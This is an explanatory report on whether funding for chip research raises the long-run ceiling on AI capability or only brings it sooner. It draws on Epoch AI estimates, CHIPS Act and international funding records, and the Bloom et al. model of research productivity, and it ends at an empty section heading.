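# Chip research funding and the long-run ceiling on AI capability

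## What a ceiling on AI capability means and where chips enter

Research on new computer chips matters to artificial intelligence because AI systems get their abilities from very large amounts of arithmetic, and chips determine how much that arithmetic costs. A developer starts with a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, the developer runs the network on text or other examples and adjusts the weights slightly after each batch to improve its predictions. During inference, the developer or a customer runs the trained network to answer questions or carry out tasks. For more than a decade, networks that used more computation have generally performed better.

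Governments and companies spend large sums on chip research, and more money would plausibly lead to more capable AI. It might raise the highest level of capability that AI ever reaches, or it might only help AI reach the same level sooner. Telling which requires knowing what sets the highest level, and people use the word "ceiling" for at least three different things.

### Physical, attainable and method ceilings

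The physical ceiling is the best performance that the laws of physics allow for a given kind of hardware. An ordinary chip turns electrical energy into heat whenever it computes, and each kind of chip has a physical minimum of heat per operation. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), which the research group labels a rough note, divides the remaining distance among better software, better chips and more chips. The group guesses that about twelve orders of magnitude (factors of ten) remain for software, about five for the number of chips if their energy comes from Earth, and about two for improving chips of the present kind. The software figure relies on a comparison with how efficiently a human brain learns and deserves little weight. The division is still useful because the physics of chips limits only one of the three quantities.

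The attainable ceiling at a given date is the highest capability that anyone could reach by then with the hardware, money and methods available. The usual yardstick is training compute, the total number of operations that go into training a model. It is counted in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, on numbers with a fractional part. In August 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimated that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be feasible in 2030, a step up comparable to the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Epoch, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, expected electrical power to be the first limit on training runs and chip manufacturing capacity to be the next.

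Construction time also limits how fast computing power can grow. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, xAI built its Colossus cluster of over 100,000 chips in 122 days, but one to two years is more typical for a cluster of that size, and Meta's much larger Hyperion site will take four to five years. New chips don't shorten construction, though more efficient ones get more work out of the same power supply. Chip design has a more direct effect on the limit set by moving data within and between chips. According to Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, with the technology of the time and runs of at most three months, this data movement makes training inefficient beyond about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a tenth of the 2030 estimate. Faster memory and faster links between chips would raise this limit.

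There may also be a ceiling that comes from the learning method, and better chips might not move it at all. A network that predicts text makes errors, and the standard measure of those errors, called loss, falls along a smooth curve as training compute grows. Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, gives the usual form of the curve:

L = E + K × C^(−κ)

Here L is the loss, C is the training compute, and K and κ are positive constants that researchers fit to experiments. As C grows, the last term shrinks towards zero and the loss approaches E, a floor that exists partly because nobody can predict the next word of a document with certainty. Cheaper computation lets a developer use more compute and reach a lower loss, but it does not change E.

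The gain from each extra operation also depends on the method. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small networks of two designs, the transformer, which underlies present language models, and the LSTM, which preceded it. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a lenient error target, and about 29 times as much to reach a stricter one. Someone who kept running LSTMs on better hardware would therefore have fallen further behind. All of the networks had fewer than 30 million weights, tiny by current standards, so the size of the gap at the frontier is an extrapolation. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, give a cruder example, estimating that enlarging DQN, a 2013 system that learned video games, until it matched the Go program AlphaGo could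 easily have taken 1,000 times as much computation or more.

A floor under the loss may not amount to a ceiling on what AI can do. Loss measures how well a network predicts text, but developers now also train networks by rewarding successful attempts at tasks, and let them compute for longer before answering. Lu points out that researchers have not agreed on a single law for these methods, so the floor E may be a poor guide to how capable those methods can make AI.

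### How a chip does AI arithmetic

A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Its energy efficiency is the number of operations it performs per joule, and its price-performance is the computation it delivers per dollar of hardware, which engineers usually state as FLOP/s per dollar. Nvidia's H100, an older but well-documented AI chip, performs around 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and cost about $30,000. Running continuously for a year, it would perform roughly 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar of its price. *GATE* (2025), Epoch's economic model of AI and growth, uses this figure as its starting point.

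Most of the arithmetic in a neural network is matrix multiplication. Each layer turns one list of numbers into another, and each number in the output is a weighted sum of all the numbers in the input. A layer with 10,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs has 100 million weights, so one pass through it takes 100 million multiplications and nearly as many additions. The next layer then does the same with the output. The sums within a layer don't depend on one another, so a chip can work on thousands of them at once. Chips that specialise in this are called accelerators. The most common are graphics processing units (GPUs), and Google makes its own, the tensor processing unit (TPU).

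The weights are mostly stored in separate memory chips, and fetching them takes far more energy than computing with them. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, list typical energy use as about 150 femtojoules for an operation on 16-bit numbers and about 5 picojoules to read a single bit from memory. Fetching one 16-bit weight therefore takes about 500 times as much energy as the operation that uses it. Designers reduce the number of fetches by applying each fetched weight to many inputs. This works well in training, where examples arrive in large batches, but poorly when a model writes a reply word by word, and the arithmetic units are then often idle until the next weights arrive.

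For this reason, a chip's advertised speed can mislead. An explainer in the magazine Asterisk, from the period of GPT-4, said that training runs used 30 to 75 percent of peak speed at best. It also said that peak arithmetic speed had grown 90,000-fold in twenty years, while memory speed had grown 30-fold. More recent evidence shows how much depends on the rest of the chip. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold.

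Engineers improve chips in two broad ways, through process technology and through architecture. Process technology is the set of manufacturing methods that determine how small, fast and efficient a chip's transistors are. Transistors are the tiny switches that do the computing, and almost all processors today use one family of silicon transistors, called CMOS. Architecture is the arrangement of computing units, memory and the links between them. The two can improve separately. Asterisk gives the example of Google's third-generation TPU, which was two to four times as fast as a competing Nvidia GPU even though the TPU's manufacturer used an older process.

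### What makes up effective compute

Better chips are one way to get more useful computation, and developers can also spend more or find better training methods. Effective compute puts these on one scale by multiplying physical computation by the gain from better algorithms since some reference date:

effective compute = spending × FLOP per dollar × share of peak speed used × algorithmic gain

Suppose a company buys $1 billion worth of chips at the H100's rate and runs them for a year. At full speed they would perform 10²⁷ FLOP. If the company manages 40 percent of peak, it gets 4 × 10²⁶, and if its training methods need a third of the computation that the methods of the reference year needed, its effective compute is 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. (The last two rates are invented, and a real cluster also needs buildings, cooling and networking, so the billion would buy less.)

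Hernandez and Brown used an early version of this calculation. They multiplied the 300,000-fold growth in computation behind the largest AI experiments between 2012 and 2018 by a 25-fold gain in algorithms, and got 7.5 million. They credited hardware with only the pace of Moore's law, the industry trend of doubling about every two years, which comes to 11-fold even over the seven years to 2019. Bigger budgets and more chips working in parallel accounted for nearly all the rest of the 300,000-fold growth.

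Chip research directly affects FLOP per dollar. It also partly affects the share of peak speed used, because faster memory and links keep the arithmetic units busy, though much of that share depends on software. It affects algorithmic gain indirectly, since a new chip may make a previously impractical method worth using. Investors decide spending, which would have to grow the most if chips improve less than hoped, and which is already growing. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projects from 2025 trends that the largest models of 2030 will need 1,000 times the computation of the largest in 2025 and investments of hundreds of billions of dollars.

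The formula helps to clarify arguments in which each side is talking about a different term. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025), the researcher Tim Dettmers based his scepticism about human-level AI on the physical reality of computation. The outline of a later debate, FirstMark's *The End of GPU Scaling?*, gives his core claim as "GPUs won't improve meaningfully". Dan Fu, who works for a company that sells AI computing, replied that developers badly underuse the chips they have, and that designing software and hardware together could bring another order-of-magnitude gain, according to the summary in Together AI's *Research POV* (2025). Both could be right, because Dettmers was talking about what new chips will offer and Fu largely about the share of peak speed used. But a developer who already uses 40 percent of peak speed can gain at most a factor of 2.5 by raising that share,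 so the rest of Fu's order of magnitude would have to come from elsewhere, for instance from storing numbers in fewer bits.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) stresses that effective compute is a relative measure, defined only once someone picks a reference model and a performance test. The formula's terms are also not fully independent. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage grew with the amount of computation, so part of the apparent algorithmic gain depends on having enough hardware. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) allows for this by treating algorithmic efficiency as a function of the computation that a budget buys, rather than as the fixed multiplier in the simple formula.

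In GATE, better algorithms also take effect sooner than better chip designs, because they improve every chip already in use, while a new design helps only those who buy the new chip. Hardware in the model loses about 30 percent of its capacity a year through wear and obsolescence, so replacing the old chips takes some years.

Developers can use effective compute for training or for inference. A model needs to be trained only once, since anyone with the weights can copy them, whereas each use of the model takes more computation. GATE assumes that 10 to 100 times as much inference can replace about 10 times as much training, but that no amount of extra running time can make up for a model being too small for the task. Cheaper chips help with both training and inference, though extra computation brings diminishing returns in capability.

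### What faster progress changes

The physical ceiling enters the formula through electricity. Ho and colleagues calculate that running an H100 for five years at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour costs about $3,000, a tenth of the chip's price. Even if chips became almost free, users would still have to pay for power, and a dollar of electricity would buy about 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP at the H100's efficiency. A limit on FLOP per joule therefore also limits FLOP per dollar as long as energy costs money.

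Suppose the energy efficiency of CMOS chips can rise 200-fold in total, which is close to Ho and colleagues' central estimate. Suppose also that it grows 1.3-fold a year under a modest research budget and 1.4-fold a year under a generous one. These two growth rates are invented for illustration.

| Years from start | Total gain at 1.3x a year | Total gain at 1.4x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.7x | 5.4x |
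| 10 | 14x | 29x |
| 16 | 67x | 200x (limit) |
| 21 | 200x (limit) | 200x (limit) |

The generous budget gets chips to the limit sooner but doesn't change the limit. Chips reach it in about 16 years with the generous budget and about 20 with the modest one. Around year 16, the better-funded chips are three times as efficient, but that advantage disappears about four years later, when the other chips reach the same limit.

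Real progress would probably slow as it neared the limit, rather than continue at a constant rate until it got there. In GATE, the growth rate falls in proportion to the remaining distance, measured in orders of magnitude. If the same two rates apply at the start and then decline in this way, the gains after 20 years are about 28-fold and 45-fold, and neither path ever fully reaches the limit. The limit is still the same for both, but the advantage of the larger budget lasts much longer, so over the next few decades it has much the same practical effect as a higher ceiling.

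The 200-fold limit applies only to the kind of hardware Ho and colleagues describe: digital chips that represent information as electric charge, keep memory separate from logic, contain no engineered nanomaterials and lose the energy of nearly every switching event as heat. Chips that don't meet one of these conditions, for example because they compute with light or inside the memory itself, may face a different limit. Forethought estimates that chips could improve by about six orders of magnitude in all if they approached the Landauer limit, the minimum energy that erasing one bit of information must dissipate at a given temperature. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits, could in principle go further.

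If the limit is a factor of a million away, growth at the hypothetical rates of 1.3 and 1.4 times a year would reach it in about 53 and 41 years, respectively. Funding research that opened such a route would replace one physical ceiling with a higher one, provided the new hardware could be manufactured at scale and handled matrix multiplication well.

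## Who pays for chip research and what the money is spent on

Announcements of chip spending often add together four things. Long-range research looks for devices and designs that may not reach customers for ten years or more. Product development prepares the next chip or manufacturing process for sale. Factory subsidies pay companies to build plants in a particular country, mostly with existing technology. Purchases of data-centre equipment buy finished chips. Research and development improve chips, while subsidies and purchases mainly affect how many are made and where. But chip sales also pay for the next round of development.

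The American CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 gave the Department of Commerce $39 billion for factories and equipment and $11 billion for research and development. According to *Semiconductors* (2026), a Government Accountability Office audit for Congress, the department had paid factory projects $13.1 billion by April 2026 but had spent only $507 million of the research money, about 5 percent.

Only $16 million of that $507 million went to companies and other outside recipients. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a research agency within the department, spent $347 million on its own projects. Another $79 million went to administration and $64 million to closing down a cancelled award. NIST's 65 projects are mostly about measurement, such as imaging features beneath a chip's surface, and by May 2026 they had produced or were preparing 91 publications and 25 standards.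 Better measurement helps manufacturers make reliable chips, but none of this work was an attempt to build a new kind of AI processor.

### The American reversal of 2025 and 2026

Most of the research money was originally meant for a National Semiconductor Technology Center, which a new nonprofit called Natcast would run with up to $7.4 billion. Natcast planned three facilities. One, in Albany, New York, would have given researchers access to extreme ultraviolet lithography, which uses light of very short wavelength to print the finest patterns on chips. Another, in Arizona, would have made prototypes of devices that had worked in a laboratory but were not ready for a factory. University groups can rarely afford such equipment, and companies are reluctant to interrupt a production line for an experiment.

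In an August 2025 letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (2025) told Natcast's chief executive that the Biden administration had created the organisation in violation of federal law. The department cited a statute that forbids agencies to set up corporations to act for them without specific permission from Congress, and it declared the funding agreement void. Natcast laid off its staff and closed in September. *Trump Administration Overhauls CHIPS R&D Plans* (Zhang, 2025) reported that the Justice Department had earlier advised informally that the arrangement was legal, but now considered that advice mistaken. Work on all three facilities stopped under the federal programme. GAO estimated that at least two years of planning were lost, in addition to the closing costs.

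A separate programme for advanced packaging, the techniques for joining several chips closely together, also stalled. Three organisations had won $100 million each in January 2025. One stopped work in February 2026, after the department had gone months without paying it for completed milestones, and another lost its award in April.

The department now takes proposals of at least $10 million on a rolling basis until September 2029, and often asks for shares in the companies it funds. NIST staff described this to applicants as venture-capital-style funding. In April 2026, the department published a charter under which it would run the national centre itself. A month later, it had not approached the defence and energy departments or the National Science Foundation, all of which are supposed to take part.

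Since September 2025, the department has awarded or proposed at least $4.2 billion in this way. GAO lists three awards worth $900 million. In May 2026, the Department of Commerce (2026) proposed a further $2.01 billion for nine quantum computing companies. In July, it proposed $874 million for seven companies that work on chips, memory and the links between them. A $389 million package for power electronics followed in October, according to ExecutiveGov's *Commerce Plans $389M CHIPS R&D Awards for Power Chips*. The totals by purpose are as follows.

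| Purpose | Amount | Share | Largest recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum computers and factories for them | $2,013m | 48% | IBM, $1,000m |
| Manufacturing tools and materials | $706m | 17% | SandboxAQ, $500m |
| Power and harsh-environment electronics | $583m | 14% | I-Pulse, $250m |
| Links between chips, and packaging | $520m | 12% | GlobalFoundries, $300m |
| New types of memory | $245m | 6% | Kepler, $245m |
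| Processors that compute with random fluctuations | $75m | 2% | Extropic, $75m |
| Detection of counterfeit chips | $34m | 1% | OBSIDIA, $34m |

Most of these sums are still proposals. The department has to complete further checks before it signs, and the figures are usually maximums. At least two of the quantum companies had signed final agreements by late November. Atom Computing's is for up to $100 million, according to NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS R&D Award with Atom Computing* (2026), and Diraq's, which NIST announced eleven days later, is for up to $38 million.

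Extropic's $75 million is the only award in the table for changing how an AI processor computes. Its chips use natural thermal noise to draw random samples, and the department hopes they will need a fraction of the energy of conventional ones. Kepler's memory could matter at least as much, since fetching weights takes far more energy than multiplying them. Almost half the money goes to quantum computers, but they suit only a few kinds of problem, and nobody has shown that one can train a large neural network more cheaply than ordinary chips. In explaining the quantum awards, the department mentioned defence, materials, drug discovery, finance and energy, but not AI.

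Two former Commerce officials told Zhang in 2025 that they expected the new approach to favor speeding up companies' products over exploratory research. The awards only partly match that prediction. The money for quantum computing supports long-range research, though any benefit to AI is remote. GlobalFoundries' award fits the prediction better. It is for co-packaged optics, which puts optical links beside the processor, and the department expects the money to bring the technology forward by two to three years. That would raise what AI developers can attain in the meantime, but the department's estimate assumes that the technology would have arrived anyway.

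The Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, has funded chip research separately and more steadily. It began its Electronics Resurgence Initiative in 2017 with about $1.5 billion planned over five years, and started a second phase in 2023. The largest project to follow is a centre in Texas for prototyping chips built from stacked layers of different materials. DARPA committed $840 million to it in 2024 and the state of Texas $552 million, for two phases of two and a half years each. Stacking shortens the distance data has to travel, so it could ease the memory bottleneck without replacing the transistor. The National Science Foundation has also announced an initiative to move low-dimensional semiconductors, such as sheets a few atoms thick, from the laboratory to a form American manufacturers can use.

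### Britain, Europe, Japan and China

Britain has the public programme aimed most directly at replacing present AI hardware. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government body that funds risky research, launched it in 2024 with £42 million over four years, according to Data Center Dynamics. The programme originally aimed to cut the hardware cost of training large AI models more than 1,000-fold (ARIA, 2024). ARIA's *Scaling Compute* (2026) gives the target as a 1,000-fold cut in the cost of running large-scale AI. This may be a different goal, because memory speed limits a model much more when it is writing a reply than when it is being trained.

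ARIA first funded 12 projects. Some try to compute with the noise and physical dynamics that digital chips are designed to suppress, while others develop faster networks or software for estimating how a new component would affect a whole system. The budget has since grown to nearly £100 million, according to ARIA's *Scaling Compute* programme page. About half is for a laboratory that plans to build an experimental rack of AI hardware every six months. Each rack would be built around one unproven technology and used to run real models.

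The racks are needed because a component can perform well on a bench and still make little difference to a full system. An optical chip that multiplies matrices almost instantly still has to wait for data from memory. Of the first three racks, one gets more out of cheap and older GPUs, another divides work among different accelerators, and the third tests optical switches in the network. Only the fourth, with the British company Lumai, tests a new way of doing arithmetic, using light. ARIA's page repeats a claim that Lumai's technology can cut data-centre power by 90 percent and run 50 times faster, which the rack should help to check. ARIA's account of September 2026 gives no measured saving to compare with the 1,000-fold target.

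The UK government's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026) has a much larger headline figure of £1.1 billion in public and private investment. A supercomputer accounts for £750 million of this, a venture fund for up to £150 million and training for £80 million. That leaves £120 million for innovation in AI hardware, including at least £20 million for ARIA's laboratory. The supercomputer budget includes an unusual kind of support for research, a £150 million commitment to buy novel chips for inference. A start-up that knows it will have a customer can raise money more easily, though this helps less with ideas that are ten years from a working chip. The government also avoids picking a design before anyone has built it.

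The European Union has focused mostly on factories. The Chips Act of 2023 was supposed to mobilise €43 billion and raise Europe's share of world chip production from about 10 percent to 20 percent by 2030. European Parliament Research's *Chips act 2.0* (2026) found that the share was still below 10 percent, and that the act focused too much on very large factories and did too little for advanced design. One of those factories, a €30 billion Intel plant in Magdeburg, never went ahead even though Germany had promised €9.9 billion, according to Clubic's *Puces électroniques, commandes publiques, usines accélérées… La nouvelle stratégie industrielle de l'Europe*.

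The Chips Joint Undertaking, a partnership of the EU, its member states and industry, runs the research part of the EU Chips Act, with about €3.3 billion from the EU budget. Its biggest project is a pilot line at imec, a research centre in Belgium, for manufacturing processes beyond the 2-nanometre generation. The line costs €2.5 billion, of which industry is contributing €1.1 billion. It should extend CMOS, the standard chip technology, for further generations.

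The European Commission proposed a revised Chips Act in June 2026. It estimates that the industry needs €120 billion in public and private investment by 2035, including €30 billion for a single advanced factory. Until 2028, the EU's own contribution would come from existing grant programmes, according to Income Magazine's *UE estimează că are nevoie de 120 de miliarde de euro*. The European Parliament and the member states still have to negotiate the law, according to Evertiq's *EU proposes Chips Act 2.0 and Cloud and AI Act* (2026).

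Japan and China are spending more, mainly to catch up with the leading manufacturers. In November 2024, Japan's government announced at least 10 trillion yen (about $65 billion) of support for chips and AI up to fiscal 2030. The best-known beneficiary, Rapidus, produced working 2-nanometre test transistors in July 2025 and aims for mass production in 2027. China set up its third national semiconductor fund in May 2024 with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). The fund buys stakes in companies, and its two predecessors invested mainly in manufacturing. Most advanced AI chips are now made by TSMC, a Taiwanese company. A Chinese or Japanese factory that matched TSMC would increase the supply of chips and perhaps lower their price, but would not change the physical limits of CMOS.

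### What companies and investors pay for

Companies spend far more on chip research than these public programmes do. Nvidia reported spending $12.9 billion on research and development in the financial year ending in January 2025, and it has spent more since. TSMC reported about $6.4 billion for 2024. ASML, the Dutch company that builds all of the world's extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, reported €4.3 billion. Together, the three companies spent about $24 billion in a year, more than twice what Congress set aside for the whole CHIPS research programme.

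The companies' accounts don't show how much of this money goes to improving present designs and how much to replacing them, but their products suggest that nearly all of it goes to improvement. Nvidia brings out a new generation of accelerators about once a year, along with the software to run them. TSMC is developing the next few generations of its CMOS process, and ASML is developing the machines that will print the chips. Some of this work takes many years and is hard to distinguish from basic research, but each project starts from a product that customers already buy.

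Most of the visible private money for new architectures comes through start-ups. Cerebras, which makes each processor from an entire silicon wafer, raised $1.1 billion in September 2025 and another $1 billion in February 2026. Unconventional AI, a new company that aims to use the physics of circuits to compute more like a brain, raised $475 million in December 2025, before it had a product. The UK government lists five British companies, including Lumai and the chip designer Fractile, among the country's leading AI hardware firms and says some in that group are already worth over $1 billion.

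Much of the money for new architectures still goes into designs that use CMOS. Cerebras has radically changed the layout of a chip, keeping data on one wafer to avoid many slow transfers between chips. But its transistors are ordinary ones from TSMC, so it faces the same limit as Nvidia on how little energy a CMOS switch can use. Unconventional AI, Lumai and Extropic are closer to the kind of hardware that might face a different limit. Investors have put hundreds of millions of dollars into companies like these, compared with the tens of billions spent each year on improving mainstream chips.

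Some researchers think this balance is wrong. In *AI+HW 2035*, Chen, Cong and colleagues (2026) call for a 1,000-fold improvement in the efficiency of AI training and inference within ten years, by changing both models and chips. They argue that industry moves fast within the prevailing approach but neglects fundamentally new directions, and that public programmes should connect academic exploration with industrial scale. The group includes people from Nvidia, Google, AMD and IBM, who know what research companies leave out, but also many academics who could receive the funding. The 1,000-fold figure is a goal, and they do not forecast what a given budget would achieve.

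### Public research next to data-centre spending

The largest technology companies are investing hundreds of billions of dollars in AI data centres in 2026, probably more than $500 billion. Under a strict definition, public research on new AI architectures consists of ARIA's programme, worth about $127 million at the exchange rate when it launched, and Extropic's $75 million. Together these come to roughly $200 million, or 0.04 percent of $500 billion.

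A broader definition would include the whole July package, which also covers memory, optical links and packaging, and the £120 million of British innovation money. The total would then be about $1.15 billion, or 0.23 percent of the $500 billion in annual data-centre spending. Adding the quantum awards brings it to 0.6 percent. These budgets all run over several years, however, and spread over four years, the strict total is only 0.01 percent of annual data-centre spending. The true public share is higher because the calculation leaves out DARPA, Japan, China and ordinary university grants, but even ten times the strict total, without spreading it over several years, would be under half a percent.

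With a ratio this low, the research needs only a small success to pay for itself. If $200 million of research made one year's $500 billion of equipment 0.04 percent more productive, it would cover its cost, as long as someone could turn the result into chips. The low ratio doesn't prove that governments spend too little, though. Research can cost much less than the equipment it improves, and some projects could not use ten times the money because they lack people or ideas worth testing.

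### Would companies fund the research anyway?

The economic case for public funding is that a company that pays for research often gets only part of the benefit. Engineers change jobs and take what they know with them. Competitors read the patents and published papers, and take new chips apart. A supplier that develops a better machine with one chipmaker usually sells it to the others too. Economists call these benefits to others spillovers. A company ignores them when it sets its budget, so it may turn down projects that would be worthwhile for society.

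Long delays make this worse. In a hypothetical example, a project costs $100 million now and yields $300 million in benefits in ten years, half of which go to the company's rivals and customers. If the company wants a return of 15 percent a year, its $150 million share is worth only $37 million today, and it will turn the project down. A government that counts all the benefits and discounts them at 5 percent a year would value them at $184 million and go ahead. Either obstacle alone would stop the company. The benefits would be worth $74 million to it without spillovers, and $92 million with spillovers but a 5 percent discount rate.

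Companies can avoid part of the problem by sharing costs, as American chipmakers did in the SEMATECH consortium from 1987. Imec is a lasting example. According to Zhang, it began in 1984 with only government money, and by 2024 industry was paying 75 percent of its budget. The founders of Natcast, which lasted about two years, hoped for something similar. A former member of the department's advisory committee told Zhang that the centre would eventually have had to create enough value to support itself.

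The argument for public money is weakened by the size of the AI market, which is now so large that even a small share of the benefit justifies a long-term bet. A design that saved 1 percent of $500 billion in annual equipment spending would be worth $5 billion a year, so its inventor could lose most of that to imitators and still do well. Some of the biggest buyers also design their own chips. When Google improves its accelerators, it saves money in its own data centres even if a rival later copies the idea. Investors also gave Unconventional AI $475 million before it had anything to sell.

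The case for public support is weaker for companies that can already raise money, but some research takes too long for private investors. Venture capital funds typically have to return money to their investors after about ten years, so they want a start-up to be sold or listed well before then. Research on a new material or an unfamiliar physical effect can take that long before there is a company to invest in. In 2024, ARIA identified approaches between computing and physics that were hard to support under existing funding and commercial models. Investment in AI hardware has grown a great deal since, so some of those approaches might now find private backers.

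Governments also fund chips for reasons other than spillovers. The UK government argues that market forces alone are unlikely to turn British research into large British companies. That may be true, but if an American company develops the same chip just as soon, AI developers everywhere can benefit from it. A grant affects the highest level AI can reach only if it produces a chip that nobody would otherwise have made, or would have made only later.

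The American demand for shares gives taxpayers part of the profit if a funded company succeeds, and the government could use the proceeds for more research. But shares pay off only when the company keeps much of the benefit for itself, and private investors are most willing to fund those projects. An official who has to show a return will find it harder to fund a measurement technique or an open prototyping line that would help every chipmaker a little.

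## What a larger research budget buys

Extra money for chip research raises what AI can attain only if it makes chips improve faster. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) estimates that the same yearly progress in chips took 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. But its figures also imply that a larger budget can put chips several years ahead of where they would otherwise be, at least while any physical limit is far away.

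### Measuring research productivity

Bloom and colleagues, who are economists, define research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the number of researchers working on it. For chips, this means:

research productivity = growth rate of chip density ÷ effective researchers

Chip density here means the number of transistors on a processor, which has doubled about every two years since 1971. Bloom and colleagues treat this as constant growth of 35 percent a year, compounded continuously, which raises the count by 41 percent from one year to the next. They did not measure each year's growth, reasoning that any recent slowdown would only strengthen their result.

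The number of effective researchers is a measure of spending. A dollar buys much less of an engineer's time than it did in 1971, so Bloom and colleagues divide each year's research spending by the average income of men with a university degree. If chip companies spent $1 billion in a year when that average was $100,000, they would have 10,000 effective researchers. They would employ fewer than 10,000 people, because some of the money would go to equipment and materials. Dividing by wages also makes some allowance for talent. If companies have to hire weaker engineers as they expand, and pay them less, each new engineer counts as less than one researcher.

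The spending figures cover 30 chip companies and 11 makers of chip equipment worldwide. Their combined research effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. If research productivity had stayed constant, density would have been growing 18 times as fast by 2014. It was still growing at 35 percent a year, so research productivity had fallen 18-fold, declining 6.8 percent a year and halving every ten years.

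The size of the fall depends on whose research is counted. Many of these companies also make other products, so Bloom and colleagues tried weighting each company's spending by the share of its patents that concern semiconductors. For Intel, this share fell from 75 percent in 1970 to 8 percent in 2010. With this weighting, research effort rose 8-fold, compared with 26-fold under a broader count and about 350-fold for Intel's spending alone. The Intel figure is a poor guide to the industry because Intel was a very young company in 1971, with only 0.4 percent of the industry's research, and most of the 350-fold rise reflects its growth into a large company.

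The economists also revised their estimate a good deal. In a January 2017 draft, Bloom and colleagues put the rise in effort at 75-fold and the decline in productivity at about 10 percent a year. By September they had lowered the rise in effort to 18-fold, and they kept that figure in the paper the *American Economic Review* published in 2020.

Some readers questioned whether the result was surprising. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a commentary on an early version, pointed out that density had doubled about 25 times since the early 1970s. The latest doubling therefore took chips from 32 million to 64 million times the original density, and it seems natural that this needed more researchers than the first doubling. The commentary objects to the word "harder" and to steady exponential growth as the standard of comparison, but it does not dispute the numbers. By those numbers, each doubling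 of density has needed only about 14 percent more research effort than the one before.

### What doubling the effort would do

Bloom and colleagues suggest a simple formula that fits this history:

growth = a × S × A^(−b)

Here S is research effort, A is density, a is a constant, and b measures how quickly progress gets harder as density rises. If b were zero, doubling the effort would permanently double the growth rate, but when b is above zero, effort has to keep rising to hold growth steady. Research productivity fell by 6.8 percent a year while density grew by 35 percent, so b is 6.8 ÷ 35, or about 0.19.

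This value is low compared with the 3.4 that Bloom and colleagues get by the same method for the American economy as a whole, and the 4.5 to 7.2 they get for corn yields. Chips have the mildest diminishing returns of all the technologies they studied with this formula, apart from one measure of cotton yields, for which research productivity rose. Productivity in chip research has fallen quickly because companies increased their effort so much in response to demand for better chips.

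The effect of a bigger budget can be calculated from these figures, though Bloom and colleagues do not do so. According to the formula, A^b rises each year in proportion to that year's research effort, so it depends on the total of all research done so far. Density then rises with roughly the fifth power of that total. If the industry does twice as much research every year from now on as it otherwise would have, the total doesn't double at once, because it includes decades of past research. After t years, the total is 2 − e^(−0.068t) times what it would have been, and density is higher by that factor raised to the power 1/b.

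| Years after effort doubles | Density compared with trend | Lead in doublings | Lead in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4x | 0.5 | 1 |
| 5 | 3.7x | 1.9 | 4 |
| 10 | 8x | 3.0 | 6 |
| 20 | 17x | 4.1 | 8 |
| 30 | 25x | 4.6 | 9 |
| Long run | 35x | 5.1 | 10 |

Chips at first improve by 70 percent a year, but the rate falls back towards 35 percent because denser chips are harder to improve further. In the long run they improve no faster than before, but they stay about ten years ahead of where they would otherwise have been. They gain more than half of that lead in the first decade.

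The lead from a larger research budget shrinks if the increase doesn't last. If the industry doubled its research effort for five years and then returned to its old path, chips would be 1.9 doublings ahead at the end of the five years, one doubling ahead ten years later, and half a doubling ahead ten years after that. The extra research would still be useful, but it would be a shrinking share of a fast-growing total.

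These results depend less on how Bloom and colleagues count research than their 8-fold to 350-fold range might suggest.

| Research counted | Rise in effort, 1971–2014 | Yearly fall in productivity | Lead after 10 years, in doublings | Eventual lead, in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted by semiconductor patents | 8x | 4.8% | 3.4 | 7.3 |
| Main estimate | 18x | 6.8% | 3.0 | 5.1 |
| Broad count | 26x | 7.6% | 2.8 | 4.6 |
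| Intel only | 347x | 13.6% | 2.1 | 2.6 |

The eventual lead varies almost threefold, but the lead after ten years stays between about two and three and a half doublings.

Duplicated work makes a larger difference in the short run. Twice as many researchers may produce less than twice as many ideas, because some researchers will solve the same problems. Economists allow for this by replacing S in the formula with S^λ, where λ is below one. When Bloom and colleagues set λ to 0.75, the yearly decline in productivity shrinks from 6.8 to 5.1 percent. Doubling the effort would then initially raise growth by 68 percent instead of 100, and the lead after ten years would be 2.4 doublings instead of 3.0. At λ = 0.5, the lead would be 1.7 doublings.

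The eventual lead is still about five doublings in each case because the historical record fixes how much growth came with a given rise in effort. If duplication explains more of the effort needed, the growing difficulty of the problems must explain less, and a company's lead fades more slowly.

Bloom and colleagues prefer λ = 1 for their main estimate, partly because dividing by wages already accounts for weaker recruits. They also expect less waste when research grows gradually than when it doubles within a year. The evidence from other fields is less favourable. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of methods, cites an analysis of many earlier estimates that found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding research inputs. Epoch's model *GATE* uses a central value of λ = 0.14 for chip research, so doubling the budget speeds up progress by only 10 percent at first, for example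 from 30 to 33 percent a year. Without the model's upper limit on chip efficiency, the eventual gain would be 1.8 doublings. GATE allows λ to be anywhere from 0.0625 to 1, so doubling the budget could immediately speed up progress by anywhere from 4 to 100 percent. This makes the effect over the next few years, which matters most for the attainable ceiling, the hardest to estimate.

### Whether the past is a good guide

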